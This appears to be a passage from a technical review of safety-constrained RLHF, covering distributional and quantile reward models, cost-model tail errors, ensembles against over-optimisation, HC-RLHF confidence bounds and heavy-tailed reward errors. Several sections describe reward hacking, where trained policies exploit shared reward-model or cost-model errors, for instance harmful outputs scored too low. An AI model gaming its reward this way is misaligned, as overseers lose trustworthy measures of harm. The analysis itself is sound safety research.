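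CS-RLHF had a smaller advantage in a broader comparison on 1,172 prompts, where human judges preferred its answers to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness 59.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The penalty weight also needs some care, because with $\lambda=30$ every answer fell in the safe region but many became less helpful.

Clipping does not determine how to weigh severity against frequency. Suppose model D produces 920 outputs with a cost of −2 and 80 with a cost of +1. Its clipped average is 0.08, the same as A's, but it produces eight times as many unsafe outputs, each much milder. A limit on the probability of harm favours A. Conditional value at risk favours D when computed over the worst 1% of outputs, where D's value is 1 and A's is 8. Over the worst 5%, it favours A, whose value is 0 while D's is still 1.

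None of these measures can reflect outputs that never appear in training. Harm that occurs in 1% of answers appears in 72% of batches of 128 answers. Harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers appears in about one batch in 79, and one-in-a-million harm, which a large service should expect every day, appears in about one batch in 7,800.

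## Models that predict a range of scores for one response

Since 2023, researchers have built models that predict a response's rating distribution, which is the spread of scores that different raters would give it, instead of a single score. A developer can then mark down a response that most raters like but a few find appalling. Most of these models predict rewards, so the worst ratings are at the low end of the distribution. If cost is reward with the sign reversed, the 5% quantile of reward corresponds to the 95% quantile of cost.

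### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company whose chatbot advises American students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of advice they badly need.

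A customer's income affects the feedback here but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, which also includes the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and passing lapses of judgement. They write $u(a,z)$ for the value of response $a$ given hidden context $z$, and $p(a,b)$ for the fraction of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ as $z$ varies.

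Ordinary preference learning has to squeeze all this into one score per response. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\ne a}p(a,c).$$

The fitted scores $\hat u$ must therefore reproduce each response's average win rate, and a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. Ranking responses this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to be compared.

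The Borda count can disagree with the average value. In one example, 60% of raters value option $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option $c$ at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and $a$ wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate to 0.60, against 0.57 for $a$ (counting each option as tying with itself), so preference learning ranks $b$ first.

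Comparisons hide how severe a harm is because they record only which response each rater preferred. A rater who finds a response catastrophic casts the same vote against it as one who finds it slightly distasteful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Suppose option $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. If $b$ is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, its average is 1. If $b$ is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, its average is −1. In both cases half the raters prefer $b$ to $a$, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

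Under mild conditions, preference learning ranks responses by their average value if disagreement has the same shape for every response. Disagreement about harmful responses is unlikely to be this uniform.

### Learning a spread from comparisons

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, predicts a distribution of values for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ and assumes a bell curve. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

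$$-\log\Phi(d),\qquad d=(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\big/\,\big(s_a^2+s_b^2\big)^{1/2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that $a$ wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the prediction falls to 59%.

The categorical version drops the bell curve. It spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values $u_1,\dots,u_{10}$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

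$$-\log\sum_{i,j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)\,o_{ij},$$

where $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i>u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a response that half the raters love and half hate.

Neither version is trained on ratings, so both must infer the spread of scores from how a response compares with several others. A divisive answer wins about half the time against both good and mediocre alternatives, which no single score can reproduce. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so in practice the model must learn this pattern across similar prompts.

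Both losses also treat the two responses' values as independent draws, although the same rater judges both responses. Suppose two answers contain the same dangerous instructions and one is better written. Raters may disagree sharply about how harmful the instructions are and still all prefer the better-written answer. To predict that preference with near certainty, the model has to keep the spreads small relative to the gap between the means, so the spreads no longer reflect the disagreement about harm.

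### Ranking by the lowest 1%

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Merging the two halves makes the criterion a hidden context, but a model could still infer it from the original prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harm. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

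They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model in several ways and used each version to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
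| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Jailbroken answers tended to be both helpful and harmful, so the two kinds of label conflicted and the predicted spread of scores was wide. Ranking by a low quantile penalised responses with a wide spread. The single-score model ranked the harmful response higher in 47 pairs, compared with 25 when ranking by the categorical model's 1% quantile.

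This 2023 result was promising but small. Ranked by their means, both distributional models did worse than the single score, so some of the low quantile's benefit only offset that loss. Nobody trained a language model on these rewards. The 1% quantile of a bell curve is also always 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so in the mean-and-variance model it penalizes disagreement at a fixed rate and doesn't separately measure the harshest 1% of raters. A developer who knows that two criteria are involved can also train a model for each, as Safe RLHF does. Siththaranjan and colleagues reply that the conflict often goes unrecorded, for instance when raters read the same instructions differently.

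Their method can at least flag such conflicts. They computed the share of variation in value that comes from the response itself; the rest comes from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the merged data. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share clearly drops on the merged data in both models, but their scales evidently don't match, so a figure of 0.53 means little by itself.

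### The Quantile Reward Model

Comparisons reveal the spread of scores only indirectly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained on absolute scores instead. His Quantile Reward Model builds on an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama-3, which stays frozen and turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. Training changes only the small layers added on top.

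Those layers use quantile regression, a standard statistical technique. Let $l$ be the true score and $v$ the prediction for the quantile at level $\tau$. The loss is

$$\ell_\tau(l,v)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(l-v) & \text{if } l\ge v,\\ (1-\tau)\,(v-l) & \text{if } l<v.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.05$, the loss is 0.95 per point when the prediction is too high and 0.05 per point when it is too low, so the best prediction has only about 5% of scores below it. If 90 raters give a response 0.8 and ten give it 0.1, predicting 0.1 has a total loss of 3.15 and predicting 0.8 has a total loss of 6.65, so the layer learns to predict 0.1. At the 50% level, the losses are 31.5 and 3.5, so it learns to predict 0.8. A model trained on squared error would predict the mean, 0.73, which no rater gave.

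Dorka fitted 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. That makes 361 separate linear models, which are tiny compared with the backbone. Only one attribute is specifically about safety, and it comes from the safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails. The distribution of a yes-or-no label is crude because it has no degrees of severity. Its 5% quantile is "unsafe" if at least 5% of similar responses have that label, and "safe" otherwise.

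A second network, the gating network, then reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute $m$ should count. Its weights $g_m$ add up to 1, and it learns them from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the average of the final distribution as the reward. The final quantiles are

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. For example, if a response scores exactly 1 for helpfulness and exactly 0 for harmlessness, with equal weights, a true mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, so its 5% quantile is 0. The formula instead gives $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.5$ at every level, so the resulting distribution has no spread. Mixing the distributions requires averaging their cumulative distribution functions, $F_{\text{mix}}(r)=\sum_m g_mF_m(r)$, and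 computing the quantiles from the result.

The formula, which averages the quantiles, describes a rater who judges every attribute and adds up the scores, if all the scores rise and fall together, whereas a mixture describes a crowd in which each rater cares about one attribute. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found low quantiles useful because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and averaging the quantiles removes that conflict, leaving only the disagreement within each attribute.

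For risk-averse training, Dorka converts the distribution into a single number,

$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

by applying the exponential to each predicted quantile and averaging. A larger $\lambda$ gives low rewards more weight. At $\lambda=5$, a response with a certain reward of 0.5 has a utility of −0.08, while one that gets 0 from half the raters and 1 from the other half has −0.50. For any single response, this utility gives the same ranking as the entropic risk measure applied to the negative of the reward, with $t=\lambda$. The lowest quantile available is 5%, though, so the worst 1% of ratings has no estimate of its own.

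RewardBench tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The closest comparison on this benchmark is with ArmoRM, which uses a similar design but predicts a single score for each attribute.

| Model (Llama-3 8B) | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
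| Quantile Reward Model | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

Dorka suspects that the overall gain of 0.4 points comes from handling conflicting labels better, but he did not test this. The distributional model scored 1.1 points lower on safety. The benchmark also uses only the average of the predicted distribution, so it can't show whether the rest of the distribution is accurate.

He then trained two policies from the same Llama-3 8B starting point, using the average reward for one and the risk-averse utility for the other. By the end of training, the two had similar average rewards, but the risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25%. Dorka concludes that risk-averse training leads to fewer extremely poor responses. However, the Quantile Reward Model both trained and judged these policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would look just as good.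 The plotted quantiles also describe the spread of ratings for a response, while Dorka's conclusion is about the output-cost distribution. Checking it would require an independent judge to count the extremely poor responses.

Fitting each quantile separately is another weakness. Two linear functions with different weights cross somewhere, so for some inputs the predicted 5% quantile will lie above the predicted 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Sorting the predictions restores their order but doesn't make them more accurate.

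### Categories and transport costs

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that predicts the share of people who would place a response in each of six categories. Each category has a reward, from 1 for "helpful, harmless" to −3 for "not helpful, harmful". Suppose 90% of people choose the top category and 10% choose "neutral helpful, harmless", worth 0.5. One model puts that 10% in "not helpful, harmless", worth −1, and another puts it in the bottom category. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, gives both mistakes the same loss. Li and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which multiplies the misplaced probability by the difference in reward between the predicted and correct categories. The loss is therefore 0.15 for the first mistake and 0.35 for the second.

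The distances must be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues also gave "helpful, harmful" a reward of −1, so models are not penalized for confusing a harmful answer with a harmless but useless one. They then trained the policy on only the average reward, which discards the predicted spread. Because they lacked real crowd data, they used a commercial language model to simulate the crowd.

### What the predicted spread measures

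A reward model can learn how much raters disagree only if its training labels record the disagreement. If two of three raters call a response safe and the dataset keeps only the majority verdict, the response gets the same label as one that all three called safe. Dorka acknowledges that preference datasets have traditionally used majority votes, and he leaves training on the raw, conflicting labels to future work. Even with one score per response, quantile regression can find a spread in the scores of responses with similar features. That spread combines rater disagreement with any real differences in quality that the frozen backbone's features don't capture.

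In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the fraction of raters preferring each response and another on the majority's choice. With MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per comparison, majority labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9%. But on PPE, another benchmark, they lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 57.1% and raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.236 to 0.295.

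Keeping every vote preserves disagreement, but raters disagree for different reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disputed comparisons from two datasets by cause and found that people disagreed about length, formatting and personal taste, as well as about whether and how a model should refuse. Scoring responses by a low quantile penalises all of these disagreements. Unless the model predicts harm separately, an answer that some raters find too long may be marked down just like one that some find dangerous. Refusals can also score lower, since raters often disagree about them.

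Some of the spread in scores may not reflect raters' opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that raters have a stable preference to report, and argues that the field lacks tools for telling when they do. If the same person would answer differently tomorrow, a wide predicted distribution still forecasts the labels correctly, but its low end no longer represents a group of people whom the response would harm.

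### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to give the predicted spread a definite meaning. Fang and colleagues show that the bell-curve model is ambiguous, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Since raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier and constant could also differ between prompts. Ranking the responses to one prompt by a low quantile would still work, because all their quantiles are scaled and shifted in the same way, but applying a fixed safety limit or pooling distributions across prompts would not.

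Their solution adds two anchors, labels recording whether a response exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If a fraction $q_k$ of judgements exceeds $\tau_k$, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1,$$

where $r$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose 84% of judgements put a response above −1 and 31% put it above 1. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −0.5, so the standard deviation is 1.33 and the mean 0.33. The safety label in Safe RLHF resembles a single anchor at zero. It would fix the constant but not the multiplier.

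Without anchors, the bell-curve model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the predicted spread added little. Anchors weakened that correlation. After training on MultiPref with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, the three anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, while the bell-curve model without anchors scored 73.2%. When Fang and colleagues used the models to choose among several responses, selecting by lower quantiles of the predicted scores gave better responses, according to a larger reward model.

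However, Fang and colleagues got the anchors from models rather than people. They scored each response with another reward model or a language-model judge and checked the score against the thresholds. A single score of this kind does not measure how much human raters differ. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from a stronger model, which the baselines did not do.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, notes that ordinary quantile regression needs its quantile levels chosen in advance and treats each one independently. It instead uses conditional optimal transport to learn a quantile function. Language models can also state a predicted distribution of raters' answers in words. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that this worked better than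 sampling the model's own answer many times. Individual predictions could still be far off. For one post with a human hate-speech score of 0.75, one model predicted 0.7 and another 0.3.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents the newest of these designs. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A small network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a set of reward scores remains. Repeating this 32 times for one response gives 32 samples, which can form several separate peaks. Quantiles read from the sorted samples can't cross, but they don't reach far into the tail, because the lowest of 32 samples lies on average near the 3% quantile. The sampler also amplifies the response's influence on the scores by a factor of seven, a common way to get sharper results, so the samples don't quite follow the distribution that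 the network learned.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 64.1 for a newer version of Dorka's model and 62.3 for ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to the new output layer because, they say, the data and backbone were the same. But the version of Dorka's model in their table is built on Llama 3.1, while theirs is built on Llama 3. The lead over Dorka's model also depends on a single benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0 and Dorka's scored 61.1. Without RMB, Dorka's model would be ahead by 64.7 to 63.9.

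Their more valuable contribution is comparing the model's predicted distributions with repeated human ratings, which neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Dorka had done. In a dataset where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses. The diffusion model's distributions were on average about 0.80 points away from the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model was closer to the human ratings than the baseline on one measure of distance but further away on two others. It predicted distributions with several peaks for 63% of the responses that had both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters nearly agreed.

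None of these checks covered harm, where there may be less disagreement to predict. In MultiPref, raters agreed completely on harmlessness in 87% of comparisons, but took opposite sides on helpfulness in 43%. The 87% figure may be high because few responses in a general-purpose dataset are harmful. In BeaverTails, where the questions were meant to provoke harmful responses, agreement on the safety label was 82%.

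The gain from risk aversion was correspondingly small. When Wang and colleagues chose among candidate responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of the mean alone, accuracy on RMB's harmlessness test rose from 74.5% to 74.7% with two candidates and from 62.5% to 62.8% with three. All these models from 2025 and 2026 predict rewards or ratings rather than costs. The successors to Safe RLHF that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists change the safety constraint or the training method, but their cost models still give each response one score.

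## How far the highest cost scores can be trusted

Tail measures depend on a cost model's highest scores, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. Severe harms are rare in training data, so the cost model has few examples of them to learn from. An output can also reach the worst 1% either because it is very harmful or because the cost model overestimated its harm, so overestimates are more common there than among the rest of the scores.

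Suppose the true costs of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The 1% of outputs with the highest scores have an average score of 3.8 but an average true cost of only 1.9. The 1% with the highest true costs average 2.7. Conditional value at risk calculated from the scores is therefore too high, and some of the outputs it averages are not among the 1% with the highest true costs.

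Training favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. A policy can lower its cost scores by writing harmless responses or by writing harmful ones that the model scores too low, and those harmful responses don't appear in the high-cost tail.

### Over-optimisation and ensembles

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's learned score keeps improving while its true quality gets worse. Observing it requires a stand-in for true quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed earlier work by Gao and colleagues and used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used the gold model to label training data for smaller reward models, trained a policy on the smaller models' scores, and then used the gold model to check whether the policy had improved.

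The usual defence is to train an ensemble of models. If they disagree about a response, at least some of them must be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores. For $k$ cost models, with the signs reversed because high costs are bad, the formulas are

$$\bar C=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k C_i,\qquad C_{\text{worst}}=\max_i C_i,\qquad C_{\text{pen}}=\bar C+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (C_i-\bar C)^2 .$$

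Suppose four cost models give a harmful response a score of 1 and a fifth mistakenly gives it −9. The mean is −1, which counts as safe, while the highest score is 1. The variance is 16, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalised score is $-1 + 0.5 \times 16 = 7$. The size of this penalty relative to the mean depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because the standard deviation also doubles.

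Taking the highest of several models' cost scores protects against underestimates, which a policy exploits in training, but makes overestimates more common. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of their scores is on average 1.16 too high. A developer who only wants to measure a fixed policy's tail may therefore do better with the models' mean score.

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and, in most cases, ensembles of five 44-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. One test used best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the best score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt and noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75%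 over the average single model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation in this setting, but taking the worst score or penalising variance did not.

With reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

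These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The label errors were random, whereas people also make systematic mistakes that every member of an ensemble would learn. The gold model is also a neural network, so it may make the same mistakes as the models it is used to evaluate.

### Why ensemble members share errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

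All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on familiar data, but their scores differed much more on the outputs of trained policies. Scores differed most between models with different pretraining. When two such models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

Ensembles were also more effective when their members had different pretraining. In a summarisation task with the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ sampling with a single model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean of the ensemble's scores usually did as well as any other way of combining them, and that using the worst score was generally inferior. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024)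 favours the worst score, so the best way to combine the scores is unsettled.

Even the more diverse ensembles had shared errors, which the policies exploited. When the goal was helpfulness, about half of a policy's answers became lists, compared with only 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a policy toward outputs very unlike those in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

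A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only from 1 to 0.84, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.8. The disagreement among members reflects only the remaining 0.2, so it greatly understates the ensemble's uncertainty.

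This may explain an older negative result. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model. Ensembles that need less compute often share even more. Some have a common backbone and a separate final layer for each member, while others give each member its own small set of adapter weights (LoRA). *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model.

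Another option is to give no verdict when the members disagree. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses this method for models that judge computer-using agents. It accepts a verdict only if models given different prompts all agree. For harmful text, a developer could send the disputed responses to human raters. Neither approach would catch an error that every member makes.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so each model in an ensemble can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt. The worst score might then simply come from the model with the largest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Safe RLHF's safety labels largely solve the problem for cost models.

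### Uncertainty-Aware PbRL

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) instead base their estimate on the number of comparisons behind each score. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware PbRL, is a form of preference-based reinforcement learning, a category that includes RLHF. People compare trajectories, such as a robot's routes through a maze or a language model's responses, and the reward is less certain for a trajectory that appears in few comparisons.

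The method sets the average reward to zero, so a trajectory with reward $r$ has probability $e^r/(e^r+1)$ of beating an average one. It describes that probability with a Beta distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like counts of votes for and against the trajectory. In simple settings one can count the votes directly, and in larger ones a neural network estimates the parameters. This distribution serves as the prior for the reward. If the trajectory has won $w_j$ comparisons against trajectory $j$ and lost $l_j$, the update is

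$$r_{\text{new}}=\log\frac{\dfrac{\alpha}{e^{r}+1}+\sum_j w_j\dfrac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r}+e^{r_j}}}{\dfrac{\beta}{e^{r}+1}+\sum_j l_j\dfrac{1}{e^{r}+e^{r_j}}}.$$

Suppose one trajectory has won three of four comparisons against average opponents, for which $r_j=0$. Starting with one vote on each side gives $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$, and the update gives $\log(7/3)=0.85$. Another trajectory that has won 300 of 400 gets 1.10. Without a prior, both would get $\log 3=1.10$, so the prior lowers the score more when there is less evidence. The method weakens this effect by counting the same votes twice, once in the prior and once in the comparisons. With a fixed prior of one vote on each side, the first trajectory would get only 0.69.

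A generative reward model learns a distribution of rewards, using a transformer to predict the mean and spread of the reward at each step. It draws samples from this distribution, improves them over several rounds of updates, and trains the transformer to match the improved values.

The resulting spread is a doubtful measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues prove that the update converges to the same best value from any starting point, so with enough rounds all the samples would reach that value and the spread would vanish. In the example above, one round is enough. They acknowledge that the samples differ because the updates stop early, but argue that the remaining variation still reflects how much evidence there is. The spread may therefore be a useful signal, but it isn't a calibrated estimate of model uncertainty.

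The policy learns to maximise conditional value at risk, here the average total reward in the worst 10% of cases. It chooses actions that minimise the expected shortfall below a threshold, which is adjusted for the reward earned so far.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes and robot tasks, each with a risky region where random noise disturbed movement. The table shows their results for a four-legged robot.

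| Method | Average reward | Average reward in worst 10% | Time steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PbRL | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| Risk-averse ensemble | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 |
| Uncertainty-Aware PbRL, uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 |
| Uncertainty-Aware PbRL, maximising the average | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| Uncertainty-Aware PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |

The full method did best in the worst cases but somewhat worse on average, and both the learned prior and the risk-averse objective contributed. But the noise in the risky region also made trajectories there more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. The experiment's design therefore made data scarce in the same region that was dangerous. If raters had compared a dangerous action thousands of times, its reward would be well established, and this kind of uncertainty could not be used to detect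 the danger.

The gains for language models were smaller. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o compare their answers to 280 prompts with those of the original models. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 59.3% with ordinary RLHF, 62.9% with distributional preference learning and 65.7% with Uncertainty-Aware PbRL. For TinyLlama-1.1B, the figures were 53.2%, 60.7% and 61.1%. Uncertainty-Aware PbRL's lead over distributional preference learning was eight prompts for the larger model and one for the smaller, which could easily be chance.

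Xu and colleagues argue that the improvement occurs because harmful sentences are rare in the data and therefore uncertain. An earlier workshop version, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), instead attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds, which would make it disagreement among raters rather than model uncertainty.

### HC-RLHF

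*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method designed to guard against sampling error in a policy's estimated average cost. This error would remain even with a perfect cost model. The method splits the prompts into two sets, trains the policy on one, and uses the other for a final safety test, because a policy may look safer than it is on the prompts it was trained on.

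For $m$ held-out responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the test computes an upper confidence bound

$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. If $U$ is at or below the limit $\tau$, the developer gets the policy. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

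To make success more likely, training uses a stricter constraint, $\bar C+K s\le\tau$. With $\delta=0.1$, batches of 64 responses and 4,000 held-out prompts, the recommended settings give a $K$ of about 0.69. This discourages a wide spread of costs but protects only weakly against a tail of very high costs. Up to 68% of outputs could still exceed the limit, according to Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean.

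The final guarantee covers only the average cost. Model A from earlier has 99% of its outputs at a cost of −2 and 1% at 8. In a typical sample of 4,000 responses, its average cost is −1.9 and the upper bound for $\delta=0.1$ is −1.88. Model A easily passes a limit of zero, even though its conditional value at risk at the worst 1% is 8. More data would only bring the bound closer to −1.9.

A rare, extreme cost can also make the guarantee on the average fail. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a cost of 800 and the rest have a cost of −2, so the true average is −1.92. There is a 67% chance that none of the 4,000 held-out responses has the high cost, and the bound is then −2. If the limit is −1.95, this policy would pass the test 67% of the time, although it should pass at most 10% of the time. The guarantee fails because the t-test assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, and here they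 do not.

Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that avoids that assumption but needs a known range of possible costs. It would add 0.17 to model A's average, but 13.6 if costs could reach 800.

A developer could use the same held-out responses to bound the frequency of unsafe outputs instead. If none of the 4,000 were unsafe, the developer could be 90% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,700. This bound would still depend on the cost model recognising unsafe outputs.

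In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy whose average cost exceeded zero. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every policy passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe policy. In a separate comparison, with a single trial at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

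When GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of 100 pairs of answers from the two methods, HC-RLHF won 46, lost 29 and tied 25. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 and lost 30, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The statistical guarantee holds wherever zero falls. They also note that the guarantee assumes deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that may fail if users learn to evade safeguards.

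### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty score depends on how often very large errors occur. They write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$.

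If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose the probability of a reward exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2}$, so that a reward above 1,000 has probability one in a million. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that produces rewards above a million in 1 of every 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, but its divergence is only about 0.00015. If the probability of exceeding $x$ were instead $e^{-x}$, a light tail, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10.

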